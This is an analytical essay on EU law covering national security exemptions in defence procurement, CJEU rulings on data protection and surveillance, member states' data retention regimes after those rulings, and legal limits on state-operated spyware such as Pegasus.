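The Commission had wanted to go further. *Simplifying defence and sensitive security procurement* (Clapp, 2026) describes plans to let governments negotiate without a published notice when jointly buying readily available equipment, and buy innovative products directly from competitive research projects, with AI among the intended technologies. The Council and the Parliament removed all the proposed new grounds for negotiating without a notice. They also suspended, until the end of 2030, the states' duty to supply procurement statistics, so the effect of the new thresholds will be harder to measure.

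The EU also lends money for arms through SAFE, a €150 billion loan programme that the Council adopted in May 2025. SAFE mainly supports joint purchases and limits how much of a product's value may come from outside Europe. Mondaq's *The EU's Defense Readiness Roadmap and Omnibus* reports that the EU's wider targets are for governments to make 40% of their defence purchases jointly by the end of 2027 and to place 55% of their defence investment with European suppliers by 2030. Governments could meet both targets without holding more competitive tenders than they do now.

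A full revision of the directive would deal more directly with exemptions, but the Commission has postponed its proposal from 9 December 2026 to, tentatively, February 2027. The delay is reportedly due to disagreements, which arose partly because the Commission wants to curb governments' use of national security exemptions. This explanation deserves some caution because it comes from a Russian state news agency citing the news outlet Rapporteur, in ПРАЙМ's *ЕК отложила реформу оборонных закупок ЕС из-за разногласий, пишут СМИ* (2026).

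### Evasion or necessity?

The figures may be low because governments never really accepted the Court's rulings and kept protecting their own arms industries. Alternatively, governments may have real security needs that tenders don't meet well and, since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, too little time to run them.

Urgency cannot explain the figures for 2011 to 2015, when most governments were in no hurry to rearm. Industrial policy fits the differences between countries better than security needs do. Lithuania, which borders both Russia and Belarus, used the directive far more than Austria or the Netherlands did, but it has no large arms manufacturer to protect, while Sweden does. However, a single big contract can swing a small country's percentage, and some countries may simply have bought more through joint programmes.

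The cost of the directive's procedures is a weak reason for not using them. The European Commission estimated that they cost buyers and bidders together about 0.3% of the contract value. It estimated that competition saves nearly nine times as much, although it based its savings assumption on civil procurement.

The necessity reading has become much stronger since 2022. Governments are trying to buy a lot at once, and Agence Europe's *Allies do not have luxury to debate whether to buy European* (2026) reports NATO secretary general Mark Rutte as saying that the money is available but European industry is not producing enough. When factories are full, a government that signs quickly gets an earlier place in the queue, even if Europe as a whole gets no more shells.

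But urgency is a reason to use the directive's fast procedure, and only rarely a reason to leave the directive. It is an even weaker reason for an exclusive 20-year contract. For such contracts, governments have to rely on Belgium's argument that they cannot safely depend on foreign suppliers. That may well be true of ammunition in a war, but a government that mainly wanted to keep a local factory open would make the same argument.

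## When does EU data protection law reach surveillance for national security?

EU data protection law applies when a state makes a company store personal data or hand it over, even for national security, but usually not when an intelligence service collects the data itself. The Court made this distinction in two judgments of 6 October 2020, despite objections from nine governments. Their objections were reasonable, because the security clauses in EU privacy laws overlap and an earlier ruling seemed to support their position.

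### What the clauses exclude and what they let states restrict

The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced a 1995 directive in May 2018 and covers most handling of personal data by companies and public bodies. The Law Enforcement Directive covers police and prosecutors, and the 2002 ePrivacy Directive covers privacy in electronic communications. Each has a scope exclusion and a restriction clause.

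| Law | Scope exclusion | Restriction clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 directive (no longer in force) | Processing of data "concerning public security, defence, State security", and state activities in criminal law (Article 3(2)) | Article 13(1) |
| ePrivacy Directive | "Activities" concerning public security, defence and state security, and state activities in criminal law (Article 1(3)) | Article 15(1): confidentiality and related rights |
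| GDPR | Activities outside the scope of EU law; member states' foreign and security policy; police work by the competent authorities (Article 2(2)) | Article 23: individuals' rights, such as access to their data |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Activities outside the scope of EU law (Article 2(3)) | Individuals' rights to information and access |

Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. The article does not mention national security, but the preamble gives it as an example. The GDPR also excludes police work, which the Law Enforcement Directive covers instead. An intelligence service protecting national security can be outside both laws.

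Article 23 of the GDPR lets states restrict some of the rights and duties the regulation creates. For example, a passenger can normally ask an airline who has received his booking records, but a state may let the airline refuse if answering would alert a terrorism suspect. The airline still has to keep the records secure.

The ePrivacy Directive was the hardest to interpret because Articles 1(3) and 15(1) deal with the same security purposes. A law that makes phone companies store call records to help catch terrorists could be an excluded activity under Article 1(3), in which case the state would have no obligations under the directive. Or it could be a restriction under Article 15(1), and the state would have to show that the law was necessary and proportionate.

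### The passenger data ruling and *Tele2*

In 2006 the Court ruled on the exclusion in the 1995 directive (C-317/04). The EU had made an agreement with the United States under which airlines passed their booking records to the American authorities, and the Commission had declared the American safeguards adequate. The European Parliament challenged both decisions, partly on privacy grounds.

The Court annulled them without reaching the privacy arguments. EU law covered the airlines' collection of the data to sell tickets. But the Court held that the 1995 directive did not apply to the transfer, even though private companies held and sent the data, because the transfer was for public security and law enforcement and took place within a framework that public authorities had set up.

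Ten years later, in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson*, the Court ruled on Swedish and British laws that made telecoms companies store their customers' communications records. It accepted that the purposes in Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive largely overlap with those in the exclusion. But it reasoned that Article 15(1) lets states adopt such measures only if they meet the directive's conditions, which makes sense only if the directive covers the measures. The Court also held that the directive covers laws on official access to the records, because a company that gives access is processing personal data. It confirmed this in a 2018 Spanish case, *Ministerio Fiscal*.

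The two rulings were hard to reconcile, and governments disagreed about whether both could stand. Ireland argued that *Tele2* had more or less implicitly reversed the 2006 ruling and that only the earlier ruling respected Article 4(2) TEU. France thought both could stand, with *Tele2* governing criminal investigations and the 2006 ruling governing state security and defence.

Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona reported these arguments in his opinion in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) and rejected both. He wrote that *Tele2* had referred explicitly to the fight against terrorism and that its reasoning extended to any other threat to national security. He added that if the rulings did conflict, the later one would prevail.

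### The two judgments of October 2020

The Court's *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (C-623/17, 2020) tested the question more directly than *Tele2* because the British scheme served only national security and foreign relations. Under a 1984 law, ministers could order telecoms companies to give the intelligence agencies the communications records of all their users, but not the content of messages and calls. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had received such data since 2001, and MI5, the domestic security service, since 2005. No court or independent authority had to approve the transfers in advance, and the agencies did not have to tell the people concerned.

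The campaign group Privacy International sued in 2015, after a parliamentary committee and others had revealed the practice. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the British agencies, thought EU law probably did not apply. Following the 2006 ruling, it asked whether the transfers served an essential state function "in substance and effect". It also believed that the conditions in *Tele2* would leave the agencies less able to deal with some threats. The agencies were looking for unknown threats, so they wanted as much data as possible to search.

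The *La Quadrature du Net* judgment (2020, C-511/18 and two joined cases) concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to keep every user's communications records for a year. The courts that referred the cases assumed that the ePrivacy Directive applied, but the governments of the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, France, Cyprus, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom told the Court of Justice that it did not.

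They mainly argued that Article 4(2) TEU leaves intelligence work to the states alone. They said that the exclusion in the ePrivacy Directive reflects this division of powers and would have no practical effect if national security measures had to comply with the directive. They also relied on the 2006 ruling.

The Court decided whether the exclusion applied by looking at who carries out the activity. The exclusion covers activities of the state or its authorities, "unrelated to fields in which individuals are active". It doesn't cover a law that requires phone companies to store their customers' data or send it to an agency, because that law regulates the companies and they carry out the storage and transfer. The exclusion still has a purpose on this reading, because it covers whatever the agencies do without imposing duties on companies.

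The Advocate General had given a practical reason for the same conclusion. If "activities" included passing laws, a state could avoid every safeguard in the directive by invoking a concept as vague as national security.

On Article 4(2), the Court accepted that states define their essential security interests and choose how to protect them. But it held that the "mere fact" that a state has acted to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". It cited *ZZ*, the Austrian passport case and a 2020 judgment against Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic over the relocation of asylum seekers. In all three, the EU already regulated the field, and a state gave security as its reason for not complying. The Court treated the telecoms companies' handling of data in the same way.

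The Court then distinguished the 2006 ruling because the directive at issue there was worded differently. The 1995 directive had excluded "processing operations" concerning security, whoever carried them out, whereas the ePrivacy Directive excludes only "activities" of the state. The Court noted that the GDPR follows the ePrivacy Directive's approach, since it excludes police work only when the competent authorities do it. The Advocate General had also suggested that the 2006 case was different because it involved cooperation with a foreign power, but the Court did not adopt this reason.

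Tzanou and Karyda (2022), in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, agree that EU law should apply but call the Court's way of distinguishing the 2006 ruling circular. They argue that the differences in wording are slight and that the 1995 directive also had a restriction clause. They would have preferred the Court to abandon the 2006 ruling openly, which they think would also have persuaded more governments.

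Their objection seems right. In *Tele2*, the Court reasoned that a clause allowing restrictions for security would be pointless if the law did not cover security measures. The same reasoning would have brought the airlines' transfers under the 1995 directive. That directive has since been repealed, so the inconsistency now has little effect on data protection. But the Court accepted that an exclusion can cover private companies if EU legislators define it by an activity's purpose rather than by who carries it out.

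The governments also argued that if the treaty reserves national security to the states, the EU cannot take it over by writing a restriction clause into a directive. The directive's wording cannot settle that argument. The Court's reply depends on treating a duty on a phone company as regulation of a business, even when the duty's only purpose is to supply an intelligence agency with data. Nearly all communications pass through companies, so this reasoning brings a great deal of intelligence work under EU law. But on the governments' view, a state could exempt any company from EU privacy law by giving a security reason, and no court could ask under EU law whether the reason was a good one.

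After deciding that the ePrivacy Directive applied, the Court ruled out orders to send everyone's data to the agencies but allowed the temporary storage orders described earlier.

### An order, a tap and a purchase

The working rule is that EU law applies if national law imposes duties on a company, and may not apply if the state collects the data itself. For example, if an intelligence service wants to know which phones were near a railway station on a certain afternoon, EU law applies if national law requires phone companies to hand over the records, but may not apply if the service picks up the phones' signals itself.

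If a state orders phone companies to hand over their location records for national security, the ePrivacy Directive applies, and the order needs a law that satisfies Article 15(1) and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice held in Privacy International, a British case, that the directive applies even if the companies don't have to store anything extra, because sending data to the state is itself processing. The state therefore cannot avoid the directive by keeping the database itself.

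The service could instead put its own receiver near the station and pick up the phones' signals. Because this would impose no duty on any company, the ePrivacy Directive would not apply. The people affected would have to rely on their national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. If the police used the receiver to solve a crime, the Law Enforcement Directive would apply.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group that took part in the French case, argued that direct interception also breaks the rule of confidentiality and so should have to meet the conditions in Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive. The Court disagreed. As a result, EU law protects the same information more when an intelligence service gets it from a company than when the service intercepts it directly.

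Some taps involve both the company and the state. If the law required a phone company to let an intelligence service connect equipment in its exchange, the ePrivacy Directive would probably apply, because the company would have to provide access to the data. Governments also buy spyware and data-mining tools from private firms, and *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* describes the scope of EU law in this area as "unclear and convoluted". A firm that only sells a tool does not collect the data, so the company-or-state test does not clearly bring the state's use of the tool under EU law.

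Finally, the service could buy the data from a broker that gathers location records from phone apps. The broker would be selling voluntarily, so no company would be under a duty to hand over data. The British agencies also held large sets of travel, financial and commercial data. The tribunal found that EU law did not cover the data they had obtained without using binding powers, but it did not refer that point to the Court.

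If the service bought the data for national security, its part in the purchase would probably fall outside EU law. The GDPR would still apply to the broker, because the exclusion covers only data processing by state authorities. The broker would need a lawful ground for the sale, which would be hard to find if the phone's owner had agreed to share her location only for a weather forecast. The data protection authority could fine the broker but could not order the service to delete the data.

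This conclusion is an inference, because none of these rulings concerned a purchase. In his opinion in *Facebook Ireland and Schrems*, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe similarly distinguished the state's direct processing of data in its sovereign activities from commercial processing of data that public authorities later use.

### When is a public body protecting national security?

When a public body handles the data, the GDPR's national security exemption applies only if the body is also protecting national security, so the company-or-state test does not settle these cases. The Court has interpreted the national security condition strictly.

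In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (C-439/19), Latvia's road safety authority had to disclose a driver's penalty points to anyone who supplied the driver's national identification number. The Court first considered whether this fell under Article 2(2)(a) of the GDPR, which exempts activities outside the scope of EU law. It held that the exemption covers only activities by which state authorities safeguard national security, and others in the same category. Road safety is not among them, and an activity does not qualify merely because only a state would carry it out.

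The road safety authority was not doing police work either, so the exclusion for crime and public security did not apply. The GDPR therefore did, and Latvia had to justify the disclosures. The Court's press release *Judgment in Case C-439/19* (2021) explains that Latvia had not shown they were necessary for improving road safety.

An Austrian case came much closer to national security. In 2018 a parliamentary committee was investigating possible political influence over the BVT, the agency that then protected the constitution and fought terrorism. An undercover police officer who worked on street crime testified and asked for anonymity, but parliament published the minutes online with his full name. The data protection authority rejected his complaint because, as part of the executive, it thought it could not supervise parliament.

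The case reached the Court as *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024) (C-33/22). The president of the lower house of parliament argued that the committee's work was purely parliamentary, and that an inquiry into a security agency was a national security activity. The Czech government supported the second argument. They reasoned that such an inquiry checks whether the agency is protecting the country properly.

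The Court replied that the exclusion depends on the kind of activity, not on who carries it out. Even an authority whose main job is national security has to follow the GDPR in its "other activities". The committee was examining suspected political influence, which did not appear to be an activity intended to safeguard national security, although the Austrian court still had to verify that. The Court's press release on the case (2024) adds that a committee whose own work had that aim would be exempt.

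The Court also pointed out that a committee can keep information secret without the exclusion, because Austria could pass a law under Article 23 that limits what the committee must tell people about their data. But the committee did not appear to have claimed that any such law allowed it to publish the undercover officer's name, or that doing so was necessary for national security, and it is hard to see how it could have been.

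The Court did not explain where a security agency's "other activities" begin, and it gave no examples. Payroll plausibly counts, but vetting recruits probably does not. A data protection authority may need to know what the agency was doing before it can tell whether it has any power to investigate, and the agency has little reason to tell it.

### Foreign agencies and the charge of double standards

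If Article 4(2) TEU protects European agencies to some extent, American agencies might expect similar treatment. Facebook relied on an argument of this kind in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020) (C-311/18), known as *Schrems II*. Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had asked the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook's Irish company from sending his data to its American parent, where US intelligence agencies could obtain it. Facebook argued that EU law did not cover the transfer because the agencies might use the data for national security.

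The Court held that Article 4(2) concerns only the EU's member states, so it was irrelevant to American agencies. The transfer was also between two companies, and none of the GDPR's exclusions covered it. Under the GDPR, a company may send data abroad only if the data will receive protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU.

Saugmandsgaard Øe had also argued that Facebook's view would leave the GDPR's rules on transfers with no purpose, because a company can never rule out that a foreign agency will use the data it sends. He added that the GDPR requires the Commission to consider a foreign country's national security laws before it declares that country's protection adequate. That requirement would make little sense if national security put transfers beyond the GDPR.

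The Court then found that American surveillance law did not limit the agencies to what was strictly necessary or give Europeans an effective remedy. It therefore struck down Privacy Shield, the Commission's decision that allowed transfers to participating American companies. But it upheld the standard contract terms that companies can use instead, according to its press release *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020). Companies that rely on these terms still have to check whether the law of the destination country lets the recipient honour them.

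The ruling brought accusations of double standards. Kerry (2021), in *The oracle at Luxembourg*, contrasts the EU's limited authority over its own members' national security with the Court's use of the Charter to judge American surveillance. *Schrems ruling*, an article on the Law Society of Ireland's website, says the judgment "smacks of hypocrisy", citing a finding by the EU's own Fundamental Rights Agency that only a small fraction of member states give their citizens the protection the Court would require of the United States. Harvard's JOLT Digest likewise notes that member states' standards often fall short.

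The charge weakened less than three months later, when the Court applied the same Charter to British, French and Belgian surveillance laws. A member state that forces its phone companies to hand over data now has to satisfy the Court too. The EU also has a legal reason to treat member states and foreign countries differently, because it cannot run its members' intelligence services but can decide when companies may send Europeans' data abroad.

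The charge of a double standard still holds for direct interception. When the Court judges a foreign country's protection, it looks at everything that country's agencies may do with the data, including what they collect themselves. In *Schrems II* it objected that American agencies could intercept data on its way to the United States without any judicial review. If a member state's agency intercepted the same data with only its own equipment, the ePrivacy Directive would not apply. People in that country could go to their national courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights, which they cannot do against an American agency. How much that helps depends on national safeguards, which the Fundamental Rights Agency found inadequate in most member states.

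The EU also has more leverage here over the United States than over its own members, because American companies need the data. *Schrems III*, an issue brief from the law and economics think tank ICLE, reports that President Biden signed an executive order on data protection in October 2022 to resolve the uncertainty after the ruling. In July 2023 the Commission again declared American data protection adequate.

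## What did governments do after the rulings on data retention?

After losing in the Court, France, Denmark and Ireland kept general data retention by basing it on the one ground the Court had left open, a serious threat to national security. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled much of its national law instead, and Germany stopped enforcing its own. The EU had ordered retention in a 2006 directive, which the Court annulled in 2014 because it covered everybody's communications without distinction or limit. Many governments kept the national laws they had passed to carry it out, and EU law still governs such laws because they impose duties on companies.

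### The graded scheme

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court made the types of data that can be retained depend on the importance of the aim. The conditions below come from the operative part of the ruling, which FRA's *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment* reproduces.

| Data | Whose | Permitted aims | Time limit and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Everyone's | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | As long as strictly necessary, renewable if the threat persists; review by a court or an independent body with binding powers |
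| Traffic and location data | People or places selected by objective criteria | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security | As long as strictly necessary, renewable |
| IP addresses of internet connections | Everyone's | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security | As long as strictly necessary |
| Identity data, such as a subscriber's name | Everyone's | National security, public security, any crime | No specific limit |
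| Data that a company already holds ("quick freeze") | People relevant to an investigation | National security, serious crime | A specified period; judicial review of the order |

An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection. A quick freeze stops a company from deleting records it still has, so it does not help with records the company has already deleted.

To order retention under the first row, a government needs solid grounds for believing that the threat is real, and the retention must not become systematic. But the Court set no maximum number of renewals, so a government that faces a lasting threat can argue for a new order every year.

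The Court also let states make phone companies run automated analysis on everyone's traffic and location data, but only for national security. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, by European Parliament researchers Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), lists the conditions. The analysis must have a time limit and effective review, and the authority must publish general information about it. The models must use criteria set in advance rather than learn their own, and a person must check every positive result.

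### France's yearly orders

France's highest administrative court, the Council of State (Conseil d'État), had asked the Court of Justice whether the right to security and the member states' sole responsibility for national security justified general data retention, according to the Council's later decision. The Court of Justice's answer was mostly no.

The Council of State decided *French Data Network* on 21 April 2021. It refused the government's request to disregard the Court's ruling as beyond the Court's powers, but added that it would not apply EU law if doing so left constitutional aims such as the fight against terrorism without effective protection. It then interpreted the ruling in a way that avoided the conflict. It held that France faced a serious enough threat to justify storing everyone's traffic and location data, as long as the government regularly reassessed the threat. Storing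 everyone's data to fight crime was illegal, but investigators of serious crime could use a "quick freeze" to preserve data that companies already held for national security.

In *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data in Light of Recent Case*, Rojszczak compares how the French and Belgian courts understood the same judgment and accuses the Council of State of distorting it.

The government had six months to change its rules. One day before the deadline, the prime minister ordered general data retention for one year in *Décret n° 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021*, citing a "serious and present" threat to national security. The next order, *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022*, had the same title and one-year period.

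Two people challenged the second decree three days after the prime minister signed it. The Conseil d'État (2023) ruled about eight months later, on 30 June 2023, when the twelve-month decree had less than four months left to run. Anyone who objects to the next decree has to bring a new case, so a review this slow does little to stop a decree before it expires.

The legal scholar L. M. Landerer, cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, thinks France is "creatively exploiting" the national security condition. French prosecutors have affirmed a threat to national security continuously since 1994, and Landerer thinks this has made general retention the rule rather than the exception. France's two highest courts accept the practice, but scholars still disagree about whether it complies with the Court's rulings.

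The French government has a reasonable case that the threat is real, since terrorists have attacked the country repeatedly and a real threat can last a long time. But the Court allowed general retention as a response to particular circumstances. If a state can describe the same circumstances every year for three decades, the time limit seems to add little.

### Belgium, Denmark and Ireland

Belgium's Constitutional Court ruled one day after the French decision. It annulled several provisions of the 2016 retention law and left the legislature to write a new one, in which general retention would have to be the exception.

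In 2022 the Belgian parliament passed a data retention law that selects areas partly by their rate of serious crime and also covers places such as airports and railway stations. If most districts reach the threshold crime rate, such a law will cover most of the population. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, calls the Belgian and Danish schemes general retention "in disguise", according to Mildebrath and González Vidal.

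Five new lawsuits brought other parts of the Belgian law back to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU). These provisions concern the data that companies store to combat fraud, misuse of their networks and security breaches. On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to reject several of them, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). The law covers a very broad set of data and in some circumstances lets the companies decide what to keep and for how long. He also advised that a national court may not temporarily keep such rules in force if they are incompatible with EU law. The Court has not yet ruled.

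Denmark changed its law in 2022 to use two of the Court's categories. The justice minister can order general retention for up to a year at a time because of a threat to national security. A separate scheme for serious crime targets certain people and areas.

Ireland followed the Court's scheme more closely. Companies store telephone and internet traffic data for at most 12 months, and only if the High Court has made an order on national security grounds. The authorities may consult those records only for state security. They can obtain IP addresses for serious crime and a subscriber's identity for any crime. A judge makes the order, whereas in France the prime minister imposes it and a judge reviews it afterwards.

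Other states mostly left their general retention laws alone. Italian companies keep telephone records for 24 months and internet traffic data for 12, but in effect they keep both for six years when the police are investigating organised crime or terrorism. Italy's data protection authority objected to the six years, but the Court of Cassation has repeatedly upheld them. Some national authorities call their system targeted because it has a time limit, but a time limit alone does not count as targeting under the EU Court of Justice's case law. EDRi's *Joint civil society response to the Commission's call for evidence* says that a majority of member states break the case law, and asks the Commission to sue them before it proposes any new law.

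### The Court's later rulings on crime and IP addresses

The Irish reforms followed a murder case. A man convicted of a 2012 killing had challenged the law under which the police obtained his phone records, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether general retention was permissible for crimes that serious. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (C-140/20) held that it was not. The Court also rejected the Commission's suggestion that particularly serious crime be treated as a threat to national security, keeping the distinction it had drawn between the two in 2020.

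The Court left national law to determine, within limits, whether a trial may use evidence from unlawfully stored data, and the Irish courts upheld the conviction. Prosecutors may therefore be able to use such evidence even after a court finds the retention law unlawful.

The German law at issue in *SpaceNet* (C-793/19) was much milder than the Irish one. Companies had to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four, and the law exempted some kinds of communication. In his opinion (CJEU, 2021), Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona wrote that the case again showed how much the rulings troubled some member states, but he did not propose that the Court change its position. The Court agreed in September 2022. Even a few weeks of everyone's records can reveal where people live and whom they see, so a short retention period does not make it lawful to keep everyone's data to fight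 crime.

The Court was more lenient in a 2024 case about online piracy (C-470/21). Copyright holders collected the IP addresses of people suspected of illegally sharing films and music, and Hadopi, a French agency, asked internet companies for their names so it could send them warnings. Under the Court's 2020 rules, a state could make companies keep everyone's IP addresses only to address serious crime or graver threats, and few people would consider sharing a film a serious crime.

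The Court ruled on 30 April 2024 that a state may require general storage of IP addresses to fight crime of any kind if nobody can use them to draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. Companies must therefore keep the different types of data strictly apart. The Conseil d'État had asked for this clarification in July 2021, after four associations tried to have the anti-piracy system annulled, according to its *Protection des droits d'auteur contre le piratage*.

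Lawyers disagree about how broadly the Hadopi ruling applies. Some see it as a reversal, others as a refinement or a decision tied to the facts of one scheme. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, insists that the reasoning does not extend to traffic and location data. Szpunar disagrees in his opinion on the Belgian law. He would let states store everyone's traffic and location data for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting ordinary crime, if companies keep the categories in genuinely separate systems and store no more than is strictly necessary.

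If the Court agrees, governments will need the national security exception much less. But separation seems a weaker safeguard for location data than for IP addresses. An IP address reveals little until someone links it to a name or a list of websites, whereas a month of one phone's movements shows on its own where the owner sleeps and works.

### How security data reach criminal investigations

French detectives may want to know which phones were near a warehouse that was burgled eight months ago. The phone company may still have the location records only because the prime minister ordered it to keep them for national security. The detectives can't access those records directly, but a quick-freeze order can require the company to preserve the relevant ones, which the investigation can then obtain. Mildebrath and González Vidal write that the French mechanism appears to allow this for serious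 crime.

The Court allows authorities to use stored data only for the purpose that justified storing them or for a more important one. They may therefore use data stored to fight serious crime to protect national security, but not the other way around. In the Irish case, Denmark argued that the police should have access to data that companies were already lawfully storing for national security. The Court replied that access would then depend on whether the country happened to face a threat to national security, which has nothing to do with the crime, and that the ban on general retention for fighting crime would become meaningless.

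Denmark's argument has some force, because the storage has already intruded on everyone's privacy and ignoring records that could identify a murderer seems wasteful. But if detectives come to depend on the records, a government has a strong reason to find that the threat to national security persists. In France, the same yearly order now serves both national security and criminal investigations, and a 2023 Sénat report on connection data in criminal investigations described the legal position as uncertain.

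The Irish restriction on access avoids this problem in theory, but it works only if the authorities observe it, because the companies hold the same records either way.

### Plans for a new EU law

The Commission has been considering a replacement for the annulled directive since an expert group it set up in 2023 recommended common rules. It planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly propose a law by mid-year, but it had not published the assessment by July 2026. González Vidal and Mildebrath (2026), in *Towards new EU data retention rules*, thought a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

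After years without a working retention duty, Germany has meanwhile moved ahead with a retention law. The government's bill, which reached parliament in June, would make internet companies keep records for three months of which customer had which IP address (Nicolas, *Bundesregierung*, 2026). It also includes a quick freeze for certain traffic and location data. The bill was still before the Bundestag on 16 November, when the opposition Pirate Party urged members to reject it (Piratenpartei, *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht*, 2026). The bill relies on the Court's leniency towards IP addresses and does not require a national security threat.

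There is little evidence that retention solves crimes. In a 2020 study for the Commission, police forces could not provide reliable figures on how often the data had been decisive. A 2026 study of 11 countries found that crime fell after governments introduced retention, but only after at least a year. The study attributed the fall to people's sense that the state was watching them, not to more arrests. Older figures suggest that long storage periods add little, because around 90% of the records that police requested were no more than six months old.

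In 2025, fifteen governments sent the Council written views on a new law. They objected strongly to targeted retention, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Outcome Paper* (2025). They argued that the police do not know in advance where a murder will happen, and that criminals can move to an area without retention or use somebody else's phone. Some also feared that selecting people by their criminal records would be discriminatory. Most wanted companies to keep data for about a year, with the main safeguards applying when the police ask to see it.

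Most governments want future EU legislation to exclude national rules on storing data for national security and on access to that data, "regardless of which national authority requests access". This wording would cover requests from the police as well as from an intelligence service. An exclusion based on purpose might also succeed where the governments' earlier arguments failed, since the Court has accepted that EU legislators can exclude private companies' activities in that way.

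Excluding these national rules from a new retention law would not take them outside EU law, because the ePrivacy Directive would still apply. Mildebrath and González Vidal expect that governments might therefore ask for the same exclusion in the directive and the EU's data protection laws. This exclusion would narrow the reach of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, although the European Court of Human Rights could still review the rules. The Court of Justice might also be able to review them, for example if a retention duty restricted companies' freedom to offer services across borders. A similar demand held up negotiations on the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, which the Commission has since withdrawn.

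France, Denmark and Ireland responded to legal defeat by rebuilding their data retention rules around the exception the Court permitted. The exclusion most governments now want would free those rules from the time limits and independent review that the Court attached to the exception.

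## What limits apply when a state spies with its own tools?

When an intelligence service buys spyware and runs it itself, the main limits are national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. EU privacy law rarely applies, because the state does not require a company to do anything. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has restricted the use of spyware against journalists even when the state operates it, but intelligence services may try to rely on a vague clause in that law.

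### Why EU privacy law rarely applies

Spyware exploits flaws in a phone or computer to secretly take information from it. Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, can read encrypted messages, copy photos, listen to calls and turn on the microphone and camera. It can get into a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Because it takes messages directly from the phone, an agency using Pegasus does not need a phone company to store or hand over anything.

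In *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, the legal scholars Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou conclude that using Pegasus for national security falls outside EU law. NSO's involvement doesn't change this, because the company is not a telecoms provider or another firm that EU rules bind. But police who use Pegasus to solve a crime must follow the Law Enforcement Directive.

The limits on analysis software are less clear. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled against the police in Hesse and Hamburg using software from the American company Palantir to find links between people, organisations and events. In Hesse the software drew on three police databases and on traffic data from phone companies, among other sources. If an intelligence service ran the same program, a narrow reading of the EU Court of Justice's 2020 rulings would leave it outside EU law. Another scholar, Korff,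 argues for a broader reading, because intelligence services exchange data with police forces and EU agencies that are bound by EU law. This argument seems stronger for the data they exchange than for data a service keeps to itself.

Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou propose applying EU law whenever a national security measure monitors people in the EU or processes their personal data, no matter who handles the data. They borrow the idea from the GDPR, which applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. A state could then no longer avoid EU law by running a tool itself or by relabelling police work as national security. It could still restrict people's rights for security reasons, but it would have to justify doing so.

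The obvious objection is that Article 4(2) TEU leaves national security to the states. The two scholars answer that, according to the Court, a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. But the Court said this about activities that an EU law already covered, so it does not show that EU law covers an agency's own hacking. The GDPR rule they borrow has a similar weakness, because it determines where the regulation applies, not which activities it covers. They also rely on the Charter's right to data protection, but accept that the Charter does not apply outside the scope of EU law. They think amending the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive would probably be the best solution, but admit that this is not very realistic at the moment. Their proposal is more convincing as advice to legislators than as an interpretation of current law.

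### The Pegasus inquiry

In July 2021 a group of journalists, campaigners and researchers reported on a list of around 50,000 phone numbers that users of Pegasus, NSO's spyware, may have targeted. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, in March 2022. According to the Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023), NSO had sold its products to 22 customers in 14 member states. Governments had used spyware illegitimately in at least Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain, and the committee had suspicions about Cyprus.

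Some governments refused to comment on their use of spyware, citing Article 4(2). The committee complained that national authorities interpreted national security so broadly that outsiders could hardly understand how they justified the spying. It insisted that a government must show that national security would be compromised in the particular case. In the full report, the European Parliament (2023) listed refusal to provide information as an example of maladministration.

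The European Commission did not press governments much harder. It wrote to six of them for clarification, and in December 2022 it asked all member states how they defined national security, who could authorise spyware and who reviewed its use. A large majority had replied by March 2023, but the Commission set no date for finishing its assessment. It considered breaches of EU law in this area a matter for national authorities. The committee accepted that the Commission has no powers over national security, but argued that spyware was not entirely outside EU law.

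One of the committee's legal arguments, which Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou discuss, was that spyware restricts the protection the ePrivacy Directive gives to people's devices. If so, a state would have to justify using it under the directive. The argument would probably fail for an intelligence service's own operations, because the Court has already held that the directive does not cover direct interception by the state.

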